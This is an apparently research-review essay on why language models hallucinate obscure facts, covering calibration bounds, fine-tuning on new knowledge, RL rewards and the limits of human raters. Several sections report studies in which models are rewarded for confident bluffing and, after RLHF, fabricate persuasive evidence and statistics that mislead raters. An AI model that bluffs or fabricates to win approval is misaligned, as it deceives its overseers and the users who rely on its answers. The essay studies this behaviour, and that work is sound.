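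Kalai and colleagues give the rule of thumb that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, base models should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. For a perfectly calibrated model, the full formula gives a minimum of about 18.9% with a billion training examples, but only about 7.7% with a million. They also prove that some calibrated models hallucinate at a rate hardly above the singleton rate, the share of facts that appear exactly once, so no proof could establish a much higher minimum for all calibrated models.

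Pretraining tends to keep $\delta$ small. The training objective rewards a model for giving high probability to real text. If $\delta$ were large, the model could improve its score by scaling all its above-threshold probabilities up or down together, and training should make a change this simple.

### What the bound leaves open

Both papers argue that hallucination is not inevitable. A model that always answers "I don't know" never states a falsehood. Such a model is badly calibrated. If 95% of the training examples give a real answer, its $\delta$ is 0.95, so the bound no longer requires any errors. Kalai and colleagues mention a more useful example, a system that answers from a fixed database and a calculator and otherwise outputs "I don't know".

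The bound therefore need not hold if post-training makes a model less calibrated. In OpenAI's multiple-choice tests, GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. But a less calibrated model won't necessarily abstain, and Kalai and colleagues argue that most benchmarks reward guessing instead.

The bound also doesn't apply to facts that a model can work out from a pattern, such as sums. For facts that tend to appear more than once, Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a base model to err. They give the example of published articles, whose titles usually appear on several web pages. If models invent references anyway, something else must be the cause, such as limited capacity. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why BLOOM failed on three quarters of the questions with about ten relevant documents.

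The other assumptions favor the model. Real training text contains falsehoods, and real users ask about things the text doesn't cover. Kalai and colleagues expect even higher error rates under those conditions.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship in small experiments. They trained bigram models, which predict each item from only the one before it, on 10,000 statements about films. By changing how often they repeated facts, they raised the singleton rate from 0% to 100%, and the hallucination rate (the share of generated statements that were false) rose from about 0% to about 50%. A perfectly calibrated model should have reached nearly 100%. These models became less calibrated as singletons became more common, so the lower figure is compatible with the theorem. The exact relationship varied so much between models and datasets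 that Miao and Kearns treat the bound as a qualitative guide.

They then deliberately miscalibrated models by repeating a small part of the training data, in some cases only 5%. The models became overconfident about the repeated facts, and hallucination fell by up to 40% with no loss of accuracy. The drop was statistically significant in six of the eight configurations. This supports the theorem's claim that calibration matters, and it challenges the common practice of removing all duplicates from training data. But the experiments used bigram models and fine-tuned language models, so they don't show how large the effect would be in full-scale pretraining.

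### How frequent facts could crowd out rare ones

*PretrainRL* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) gives a different account, for facts that are in the training text but that the model fails to learn. It attributes the failure to competition between facts of the same type. Suppose the statement that brand A's shoes are red appears in the training text 1,000 times as often as the statement that brand B's shoes are blue. A model can do well in training by learning that shoes are red and mostly ignoring the brand. When asked about brand B, it gives "red" a high probability and "blue" a low one.

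A model that took the brand into account could get both colours right and score better, so the training objective doesn't force this outcome. The explanation depends on models having limited capacity, or on the shortcut being easier to learn. Liu and colleagues give both reasons, but they don't directly test whether models ignore the subject of a question in this way.

As an example, Liu and colleagues asked a model what the Peruvian town of Yungay is the capital of. The correct answer, Yungay Province, ranked 29th among the model's 50 most probable answers, with a probability of about $6 \times 10^{-33}$. They take this as a sign that the model has weakly stored the answer. But the answer repeats the name in the question, so the model could have produced it without having stored it.

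Their remedy lowers the probability of the popular wrong answers while teaching the right one. For each type of question, they collect the wrong answers the model gives most often. They then continue training the base model using both DPO, with the correct answer as the preferred response and a popular wrong answer as the rejected one, and next-token prediction on the correct answer. The correct answers come from a database, so the training uses a factuality signal rather than human preferences.

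On PopQA, the two objectives worked much better together than either did alone:

| Base model | Before | DPO only | Next-token prediction only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 13.1% | 9.7% | 30.0% | 37.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 16.3% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 48.6% |
| Llama3-8B | 23.7% | 15.7% | 13.4% | 50.2% |

Liu and colleagues trained the models on the PopQA questions and answers, repeated three times, and then tested them on PopQA. They describe no held-out questions, so these gains show how well each method gets a model to memorise supplied answers, not that the models became better at rare facts in general. On that narrower point, the comparison supports their account, since suppressing popular wrong answers helped the models learn the right ones.

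The training also lowered Qwen3-4B's score on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, from 71.8% to 66.1%, although its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, barely changed. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the MMLU score much more, from 52.4% to 31.8%.

Liu and colleagues argue that this training should come before post-training, because a model is harder to teach new facts after post-training. However, their results show only a modest difference. On PopQA, the base version of Qwen3-4B gained 24.6 points from a starting score of 13.1%, and the post-trained version gained 22.5 points from 10.7%.

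## What feedback training can and cannot change about a rare fact

A model that gives the wrong birthday for the schoolteacher may never have learned the date from her obituary, or it may have stored the date but failed to retrieve it. Feedback training makes some of a model's possible answers more likely than others, so it has a fair chance of helping the model retrieve a stored date but much less chance of supplying one the model never learned.

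| State of the fact | The model's answers before feedback | What feedback can do |
|---|---|---|
| **Stored and recalled** | The true answer usually comes first | Preserve the fact, or damage it |
| **Stored but not recalled** | The true answer is possible, but false ones are more likely | Make the true answer more likely, if the reward favours it |
| **Not stored** | The true answer is no likelier than other plausible ones | Teach the model to abstain |

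### Facts that models store but can't recall

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia to measure storage and recall separately. To test storage, they gave the model the original passage up to the missing name or date, and had it either finish the sentence or answer a question about the fact. To test recall, they asked four questions about each fact without the passage. Two of these reversed the order of the text. For example, where the text named Oasis before the Boardwalk club, the question asked which band played its first gig at the club.

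GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, but couldn't recall 25–33% without reasoning before they answered. The leading models were only a few percentage points less likely to have stored obscure facts than popular ones, but the gap in recall often exceeded 25 points. When models reasoned before answering, they recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly.

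These results support Ye and colleagues' view that models store many rare facts they fail to retrieve. But the recall test was much stricter than the storage test, since a model had to succeed on all four questions to pass the recall test but at either of two tasks to pass the storage test. Developers also probably favour Wikipedia in pretraining. Someone with a little-read Wikipedia page is still better documented than the schoolteacher, so the results are weak evidence about whether models have stored her birthday.

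### How a reward changes the odds

The exact solution from Rafailov and colleagues, which multiplies each answer's probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ before rescaling, shows how much a reward could help. Dividing the new probability of a true answer by that of a false one cancels the rescaling:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_{\text{true}}\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_{\text{false}}\mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{\text{true}}\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{\text{false}}\mid x)} \times \exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}} - r_{\text{false}}}{\beta}\right)$$

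Here $\pi^*$ is the ideal model after RLHF. Its odds of giving a true answer rather than a false one are the odds before RLHF times a factor that depends only on the difference in reward between the two answers and on $\beta$, which sets the penalty for drifting from the original model.

Suppose the reference model answers a question correctly 10% of the time, so the odds are 1 to 9. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the true answer scores 0.3 higher than every false one, the odds rise by a factor of $e^{0.3/0.1} = e^3$, or about 20. The new odds are about 20 to 9, which is about a 69% chance of a true answer. If the true and false answers score the same, the factor is 1 and the chance stays at 10%. The table gives the results for other starting points.

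| Chance of a true answer before RLHF | False answers score 0.3 higher | No gap | True answer scores 0.3 higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6% | 10% | 69% |
| 1% | 0.05% | 1% | 17% |
| 0.1% | 0.005% | 0.1% | 2% |

The same reward raises the probability of a fact much less when the model hardly ever produces that fact. On niche questions, the difference in reward between true and false answers is also likely to be small, because raters often can't tell which answer is true.

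Another possible answer is "I don't know." If the reward model scores it 0.3 higher than any date, its odds relative to each date also rise about 20-fold, while the dates keep their relative probabilities. Feedback can thus make a model answer "I don't know" more often without making its guesses at the schoolteacher's birthday more accurate.

The formula doesn't depend on whether the model has stored the fact. A rater with the obituary could consistently reward the right date, and enough of this training would teach the model that date. But the model would learn the answer to that one question only.

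### Answers too unlikely to be reinforced

Actual training falls short of the ideal solution because the algorithm can only reward answers that the model generates. If the true answer has a probability of 0.001, the chance that it appears at least once in eight samples is $1 - 0.999^8$, or about 0.8%, so more than 99% of such sets contain no true answer to reinforce.

Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, sampled eight answers to each question and compared each answer's reward with the average of the eight. If the one right answer earns 1 and the others earn 0, the average is 0.125, so training makes the right answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight earn 0, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question.

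Under RLHF, eight wrong answers rarely get identical scores, because the reward model also responds to tone and detail. These differences let training continue, but it can only favour one wrong answer over another.

The limit is less severe over a long training run. If the same question comes up 100 times, the model produces 800 answers, and the chance that at least one is right rises to about 55%. Training on other questions in between may also make the right answer more likely.

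### Schulman's case for reinforcement learning

In a 2023 talk, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman argued that imitation teaches models to guess and that RL could teach them when to stop guessing. His example, as reported by The Decoder, was a question asking for the title of the Han Solo spin-off film. Imitating the correct answer teaches a model that already knows the film is *Solo* to say what it knows, but it teaches a model that doesn't know to produce a title anyway. The people who write the training examples usually can't tell which is happening, because they don't know what the model knows.

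Schulman thought that example answers could teach a model how to express uncertainty, but not when. He thought RL could teach it when, because RL rewards the model's own right answers and penalises its wrong ones. He also thought OpenAI's method at the time was limited because its reward model learned from rankings, which record which answer a person prefers but not by how much, and because labelers sometimes lacked the information to check a claim.

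The experiments by Lin, Gao and colleagues with search-assisted biographies fit his account of imitation. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested that account more directly in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They asked Google's PaLM 2-S base model about each fact in a dataset many times, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never got it right. They then trained the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts and tested it on other questions.

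The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When the researchers stopped training at the best point, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the model had learned few of the unknown facts, and including them in the training had done almost no harm. After 50 passes it had memorised them all, and its accuracy on the test questions had fallen roughly in proportion to the number of unknown facts it had learned. When the researchers trained the model on unknown facts alone, its accuracy on test questions that the base model had reliably answered correctly fell from 95.6% at the early stopping point to 55.8% after 50 passes.

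The harm spread to types of question that weren't in the training data. Learning unknown facts about where places are could make the model worse at saying who founded a company.

Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to the unknown training questions with "I don't know". The results below are for a training set in which half the questions were known and half were unknown. They are shares of all test questions, calculated from the published accuracy on answered questions.

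| Training answer for unknown facts | Passes | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 5–10 | 43% | 57% | 0% |
| The correct answer | 50 | 39% | 61% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | 5–10 | 36% | 22% | 41% |
| "I don't know" | 50 | 34% | 21% | 44% |

The error rate fell by more than half, but accuracy also fell by about 7 points at the early stopping point. This qualifies Schulman's argument, since the model learned something about when to abstain through imitation alone. This was possible because the researchers had first found out which facts the model had already learned, and human labelers normally don't do that.

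### Does learning new facts teach guessing or cause forgetting?

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) argue instead that the damage occurs because new facts interfere with similar facts already in the model. They trained Qwen 2.5, a small open model, on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. The model's accuracy on other facts it had known well peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unknown ones. Accuracy stayed stable when the unknown facts were left out.

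To find the cause, the researchers invented places and taught the model which country each was in. Some places had realistic names, such as Bergadena, and others had random codes, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. After the model was taught a million facts with realistic names, its accuracy on real places had fallen by 39 points. With the codes, accuracy fell by no more than 4 points at any number of facts tested. Mixing random characters into the realistic names gave results in between.

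Training on either kind of name gave the model practice at stating information it hadn't previously learned. If the damage came only from a habit of guessing, both kinds should have done similar harm. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that a purely behavioural account like Schulman's can't easily explain the difference.

However, they tested only facts the model already knew well when training began. The experiment shows why a model might forget Milan's country but doesn't measure whether the model guesses more often about places it never knew. The codes also look so unlike real names that the model may have learned to guess only when it saw a code. Schulman could still be right about questions like the schoolteacher's birthday.

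Kaplan and colleagues penalised the model for moving its output probabilities away from those of a frozen copy, much as the KL penalty in RLHF does. With this penalty, the loss of accuracy on known facts shrank from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. Penalising changes to the model's internal weights worked much less well. The KL penalty in RLHF may help protect facts the model already recalls, although the study tested only supervised training.

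### The default answer to an unfamiliar question

In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) propose that a model asked about something it never learned falls back on a default answer. It learns this default from the unfamiliar questions in its training data. Because it can't fit each of those examples individually, it learns whatever response does best across all of them. They call this an intelligent "blind guess".

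In their simplest test, they trained two copies of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on multiple-choice questions. The correct answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D in the first copy's training set, but were always B or C in the second's. On new questions about familiar subjects, both models tended to choose the correct letter. As the subjects became less familiar, the first model's choices approached an even spread over the four letters, while the second's approached half B and half C.

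The same thing happened with "I don't know" on TriviaQA. A model trained to give this answer on unfamiliar questions gave it more often as test questions became less familiar. Another model was trained with "I don't know" equally often, but on random questions, and it abstained at about the same rate on familiar and unfamiliar questions. Expressions of uncertainty in the training data therefore need to appear on the questions that the model can't answer, and simply adding more of them would not be enough.

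RL also gave the model a default response to unfamiliar questions, which depended on the reward. In both versions of the experiment, a correct answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3. When abstaining also lost 3 points, guessing could never score worse than abstaining, and the model guessed on unfamiliar questions. When abstaining scored 0, guessing had the higher expected score only if the model was more than 60% likely to be right, and it increasingly abstained. These rewards came from checked answers, so the experiment supports Schulman's claim about RL but doesn't show that human preferences would teach a model to abstain in the same cases. Kang and colleagues' 2025 conference version adds supporting experiments with another model, Mistral 7B.

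### Reward models face unfamiliar questions too

A reward model is usually a language model with gaps in its knowledge. Kang and colleagues trained reward models to predict whether an answer was correct. The models gave high scores to unfamiliar answers in general, including false ones, if all the unfamiliar examples in their training data were correct answers, and low scores if those examples were all false.

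The researchers expected that overly high scores would do more harm than overly low ones. If a reward model scores an invented detail too high, RL teaches the language model to invent more. If it scores a true detail too low, the language model may just leave that detail out.

They tested this on biographies and on plots of books and films, using two reward models:

- The standard reward model learned from answers written by GPT-3.5, a different model from the one in training. Some of those answers contained true details that the reward model had no way to recognise, and high scores for them could teach it to approve unfamiliar claims.
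- The conservative reward model learned from answers written by the same Llama 2 base model that it was built on. On subjects unfamiliar to that base model, the answers were mostly wrong, so the reward model learned to give unfamiliar claims low scores.

FActScore, the automatic fact-checker from the earlier biography tests, labelled the training answers for both, adding 2 points for each correct claim and subtracting 3 for each false one.

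| Share of claims that were true | SFT only | RL with standard reward model | RL with conservative reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 47% | 53% | 64% |
| Plots | 45% | 54% | 80% |

The two RL models made about the same number of true claims, so the conservative one improved mainly by making fewer false ones. When asked about the old puppet show *Sam and Friends*, the SFT model gave an answer that included a made-up small yellow dog and his owner. The conservative model's one-sentence answer described the show as a series of short films featuring puppets, which is right about the puppets but wrong about the format.

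Ordinary RLHF already resembles the conservative method when labelers compare answers from the model being trained. But the conservative method also requires labelers to identify false claims. If they approve invented details that sound right, the reward model can learn to give high scores to unfamiliar claims.

### Training that improves recall of other facts

Training on some facts can improve a model's recall of others. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained three models with RL, giving a reward for correct answers and no reward for wrong ones. The models had to answer without reasoning first, and the researchers removed every test question about a fact that appeared in training. The table gives accuracy before and after RL on three of the four tests.

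| Model | Natural Questions (Google searches) | PopQA (many obscure subjects) | SimpleQA (very hard facts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.2% → 46.4% | 23.5% → 31.4% | 5.4% → 4.7% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 22.8% → 36.9% | 21.1% → 27.5% | 3.6% → 4.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21.4% → 34.1% | 17.0% → 22.3% | 4.2% → 3.9% |

The gains were large on Natural Questions, smaller on PopQA and absent on SimpleQA. On PopQA, SFT came within 2 points of RL for every model, a smaller gap than on Natural Questions. DPO on a fixed set of right and wrong answers added no more than about 3 points on any test.

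Most of the improvement seems to have come from answers the models could already produce occasionally. The researchers sampled 128 answers to each question from the original models and looked at the Natural Questions items those models normally got wrong. RL corrected the model's usual answer about 52% of the time when 9 to 16 of the samples were right, but only 6–13% of the time when none was. Given 256 attempts at each question, the original models came close to matching the trained ones.

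The most useful training questions, however, were those with no correct answer in 128 samples. Training on these alone produced about 83% of the full gain, compared with 31% for questions that the model already answered well. This is consistent with the sampling limit, because an answer with a probability of 0.5% will be missing from 128 samples about half the time. Some of the missing answers turned up later in training, and RL then reinforced them. On SimpleQA, correct answers were probably too rare for this to work.

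Ma and Hewitt found similar limits when they let a model reason before answering. Training GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on TriviaQA raised its accuracy by 9.9 points on TriviaQA and 4.2 points on Natural Questions. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose only 0.6 points, from 3.5% to 4.1%, which wasn't statistically significant. When answers had to match the reference exactly, the TriviaQA gain was 27.1 points, so much of that larger gain came from learning the expected form of answer.

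Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, separated recall from new learning more strictly. They trained two Qwen3 models on questions the models couldn't answer, about facts whose key terms never appeared together in large text collections. They then tested the models on other questions they had failed to answer, about different types of fact that were common in those collections. RL raised accuracy on the test questions from 0% to 10.1% for the smaller model and to 7.05% for the larger one, while SFT on the same data left both below 1%. Repeatedly sampling new answers from the model during training accounted for most of the difference.

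This is good evidence that training can help with topics it didn't cover. But the test facts were common, so the evidence applies better to Python questions that no labeler has judged than to the schoolteacher's birthday. All of these studies used factuality rewards rather than human preferences.

Reasoning may help a model recall facts that repeated sampling without reasoning would miss. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) reports that letting models reason raised the chance of getting at least one correct answer among many samples, for every model and dataset tested. The advantage often grew with the number of samples, which suggests that reasoning does more than favor answers that were already likely.

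### Internal signs that a name is familiar

A model that can't recall a fact may still be able to detect that it can't. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained a model to predict, before trying a question, whether it could answer it. As Gekhman and colleagues explain, the training target for each question was the share of the model's sampled answers that were right. This ability could carry over to topics the feedback didn't cover, because the prediction depends on what the model knows and not on the subject of the question.

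In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found patterns of activity inside Gemma 2, an open model from Google, that distinguish names the model recognises from names it doesn't. By changing these patterns artificially, they could make the chat model refuse questions about subjects it recognised, or invent details about subjects it didn't. They had found the patterns with tools trained on the base model, so the patterns probably existed before chat training, which then connected them to refusals. The study doesn't show how much of that connection came from RLHF.

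Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Internal features that lead the model to decline are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. The model answers a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan but says it doesn't know when asked about Michael Batkin, a made-up name.

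The mechanism can fail when the model recognizes a name but knows little about the person. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he didn't write. They think his name was familiar enough to suppress the refusal, even though the model couldn't recall any of his papers. A minor public figure may therefore be riskier to ask about than the schoolteacher, whose name shouldn't suppress the refusal unless she shares it with someone famous.

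## What raters and reward models reward when they cannot check the answer

A model that can detect an unfamiliar name will learn to say so only if admitting ignorance earns more reward than guessing. Under RLHF, that depends largely on how often raters notice that a guess is false.

### From the rater's screen to the reward model

Suppose a user asks what a little-cited appeal ruling decided. One answer states confidently that the court sided with the landlord, another states just as confidently that it sided with the tenant, and a third says that the model doesn't know the case. The ruling is in a subscription database that the rater can't open.

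The InstructGPT labelers scored each answer from 1 to 7, answered yes-or-no questions about it, and then ranked all the answers to the prompt. Ouyang and colleagues chose them for their judgement of sensitive content and their agreement with the researchers' rankings, not for knowledge of law or any other field. Of the 19 who answered a survey, just over a third had a master's degree and none had a doctorate. In the published excerpt of the instructions for the final evaluations, clearly false claims count against an answer, but there is no instruction to look anything up. Because labelers put helpfulness first when producing the training data, "I don't know" probably looked worse to them than an attempted answer.

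A rater who can't find the ruling has three options:

- **Skip the prompt.** The comparison never enters the data, so the topic may stay uncovered.
- **Call the answers equally good.** The researchers encouraged ties between answers of similar quality, but they dropped ties when training the reward model, which therefore learns nothing from them.
- **Pick a winner by tone, detail or confidence.** This choice does reach the reward model.

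Unless the rater happens to know the case, the only comparisons that affect the reward are those decided on something other than the truth.

Even a slight preference for confident answers can matter. If raters choose a confident answer over "I don't know" 57% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model gives the confident answer a reward 0.3 higher. In the earlier example, a gap of that size shifted the odds about 20-fold.

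Some raters have had little freedom to skip questions outside their expertise. Contractors at GlobalLogic, an outsourcing firm, rate answers from Google's Gemini models for truthfulness and other qualities. They could once skip a niche cardiology question if they had no scientific background, according to Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses*. That changed in December 2024, when they were told to "not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge", as quoted by Android Authority. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* adds that contractors were to rate the parts they understood and note what they didn't. Google replied that these ratings don't directly affect its systems, so the episode is evidence only of what raters have to judge and doesn't show how Google trained Gemini.

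### When bluffing pays

A small calculation shows how much depends on catching false answers. The payoffs are purely illustrative. An answer that the rater accepts earns 1, a fabrication that the rater detects earns −1, and "I don't know" earns 0.3. The model's answer is true with probability $p$, raters always accept true answers, and they detect a share $d$ of the fabrications. The average reward for answering is then

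$$p + (1-p)\big[(1-d) - d\big] = 1 - 2(1-p)\,d$$

For the appeal ruling, suppose the model's answer is true 10% of the time.

| Share of fabrications detected | Average reward for answering | Reward for "I don't know" | Better strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | −0.62 | 0.3 | Abstain |
| 39% | about 0.3 | 0.3 | Equal |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.3 | Bluff |

When raters catch 20% of fabrications, the model gets more than twice as much reward for bluffing as for saying "I don't know", although nine in ten of its answers are false. Even a model that was never right would get more reward by bluffing if raters caught fewer than 35% of its fabrications. The threshold also rises if raters score abstention lower. If "I don't know" scored 0 instead of 0.3, raters would have to catch about 56% of the first model's fabrications before abstaining scored as well as bluffing.

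### Raters miss errors in assertive answers

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo found in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) that crowdworkers can fall well short of these detection rates. The researchers asked five language models for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and used hidden instructions to make some answers cautious and others assertive. Crowdworkers marked the errors and were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. To estimate the true error rate, the researchers carefully checked 300 of the examples themselves. The table excludes refusals.

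| Hidden instruction | Answers in which crowdworkers marked a factual error | Answers in which the researchers marked one | First figure as a share of the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

The last column is only a rough guide to how many errors the crowdworkers caught. The two groups didn't check all the same answers, some of the crowdworkers' marks may have been mistaken, and the researchers acknowledge that their own ratings weren't strictly unbiased. But the gap is large. With the illustrative payoffs, detection rates of 21% and 9% would both favour bluffing, and the assertive bluff would earn more reward.

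The crowdworkers earned £0.60 for each pair of answers and a median of over £13 an hour, which works out to less than three minutes for a typical pair. In that time they had to read both answers and check each one for seven kinds of error.

In a separate experiment, one group of crowdworkers marked errors in answers and another scored the same answers for overall quality. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score more than any other fault, while factual errors had a much smaller effect. Raters may penalize an honest "I don't know" about an obscure ruling less than a refusal to write a product description. If they don't, the 0.3 in the example is too high.

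Hosking and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.68 between how assertive an answer seemed and its quality score, but couldn't tell which caused the other. Llama 2's chat model, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same level of quality. They call this evidence preliminary because the models differed in many ways besides RLHF.

### Higher approval without more correct answers

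In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how well the same raters judged a model's answers before and after RLHF. In the main task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The 35 raters, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide whether the model was right, and earned $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for a wrong one. In a second task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge programs, which they could run and test.

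The researchers used two reward models for the reading task, one trained on human judgements of similar arguments and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, which imitated how the students checked programs.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF |
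|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely changed, so most of the extra approval was undeserved. The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase doesn't come from a change in which questions it failed. The raters didn't become lazier either, since they used the full three minutes on the reading task both times, and the students spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF.

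Wen and colleagues then looked at why the raters were more easily misled. The model made up evidence both before and after RLHF. Before RLHF, the evidence was sometimes nonsensical, or the argument began by defending one choice and ended by defending the other. Afterward, the arguments were more consistent and the made-up evidence was more persuasive. In an answer about open-access publishing, the model fabricated statistics, and a rater cited them as a reason to agree.

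The bluffing example treats the detection rate as fixed, but training can evidently lower this rate, on which the reward depends. With the first reward model, raters withheld approval from 59% of wrong answers before RLHF and only 35% afterwards. The second figure is below the example's break-even point of 39%, but that means little because the example's payoffs are invented.

The study used small models from 2023 and tested neither rare facts nor recall. Its raters also had the passage, whereas someone judging the appeal ruling may have no text to consult. Persuasive detail would probably help a false answer at least as much when the rater has no text, although the experiment didn't test this.

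### More time and more expertise

Wen and colleagues' results suggest that removing time limits for the people who label training data isn't enough to keep raters from approving more wrong answers. Their first reward model for the reading task was trained on judgements made without time limits, yet approval of wrong answers still rose by 24 points. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the language model gave more correct answers and misled raters far less often when it was wrong. So better labels help if they are accurate enough, but Wen and colleagues consider untimed expert judgement too expensive for large-scale training.

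In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind had crowdworkers use online research to judge 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers, and compared the verdicts with those of high-quality raters. A single crowdworker was right 75.1% of the time and judged about 25 sentences an hour. Taking the majority verdict of five or six people raised accuracy to 80.6%, but at that speed they would need over two hours of combined work to check a ten-sentence answer.

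Practice helped too. In a later round, individuals from the same pool of raters reached 82.7% without AI help. Raters in that round, with and without help, averaged only 13 sentences an hour, so some of the gain may have come from working more slowly.

There is less evidence about specialists. Hosking and colleagues were careful researchers but not experts in the subjects of the answers, and they found several times as many errors as their crowdworkers did. Wen and colleagues didn't compare raters of different ability. A property lawyer with access to the database could presumably settle the question about the appeal ruling in minutes. But a cardiology question would need a different specialist, and no specialist would know the schoolteacher's birthday.

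### AI assistance for raters

Jain and colleagues also built an AI rater that searches the web, selects quotations and judges each claim. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, used the most common verdict, and treated the level of agreement as its confidence. The AI rater was more accurate than the crowd overall, but on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right on 60.5%, while the crowd's majority verdict was right on 71.3%. Sending only those sentences to people gave better results than using the AI rater or the crowd alone.

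| Who judged the sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Crowd majority | 80.6% |
| AI rater | 87.7% |
| AI rater, with the crowd judging its 280 least certain sentences | 89.3% |
| The same, with the crowd seeing the AI's search results and quotations | 91.3% |

The researchers tried nine forms of assistance on the low-confidence sentences, and only one improved accuracy significantly. It showed search results and quotations without a verdict, and it raised individual raters' accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. When raters also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts, they did much better where the AI was right but worse where it was wrong, so their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. Once the raters had more practice, the quotations no longer helped, and showing everything, including verdicts and confidence, made them less accurate. Jain and colleagues cite a similar limit for CriticGPT, an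 OpenAI model that writes critiques for raters. It outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than it did alone.

These averages come from a realistic mix of user requests, so they may overstate how well the method works on niche topics. An AI rater that relies on web search can't confirm a birthday that appears only in an undigitised newspaper. The study's scoring also counts unsupported claims as inaccurate. Training on that rule would discourage bluffing, much as a conservative reward model does, but would also penalise true answers that nobody could confirm. Having the model cite a source with each answer would make the rater's job easier, if the model can find one.

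### Reward models that favour stated confidence

Raters judge only a small sample of answers, and the reward model scores the rest. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether reward models score an answer higher just because it states high confidence. The researchers took pairs of answers from RewardBench, a public test set that labels one answer in each pair as better. They made two copies of each answer that differed only in an added confidence score, chosen at random from 7 to 10 for one copy and from 0 to 3 for the other. The reward models consistently scored the high-confidence copy higher, even when the answer was the one labelled as worse in its original pair.

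For the appeal ruling, a reward model with this bias would score "the court sided with the landlord, confidence 9" higher than the same claim with "confidence 2". The model in training can get that extra reward even with no information about the case.

Leng and colleagues tried two remedies. The first retrains the reward model to prefer high confidence on the better answer of each pair and low confidence on the worse one. The second leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its score during RL:

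$$r = \hat r + 2\,(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5)$$

Here $\hat r$ is the score for the answer with its confidence statement removed, $\bar r$ is a running average of such scores, and $s$ is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. A confidence of 0.9 adds 0.8 to the reward if the answer scores one point above average and subtracts 0.8 if it scores one point below.

The table shows results on multiple-choice questions that test professional knowledge, which the models answered directly. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that were right.

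| Training | Llama 3 8B accuracy | Llama 3 8B calibration error | Mistral 7B accuracy | Mistral 7B calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 48.0% | 43.1 points | 50.3% | 41.3 points |
| Ordinary RLHF | 50.5% | 40.8 points | 49.9% | 43.0 points |
| RLHF with retrained reward model | 50.2% | 38.5 points | 50.2% | 37.2 points |
| RLHF with adjusted score | 48.0% | 33.2 points | 50.5% | 36.9 points |

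Leng and colleagues' figures show mixed effects of ordinary RLHF on calibration, although they write that it made calibration worse. On these questions, calibration worsened for Mistral and improved for Llama 3, whose accuracy rose by about as much as its calibration error fell. The evidence that reward models favour high confidence scores is stronger than the evidence that RLHF always makes models less calibrated.

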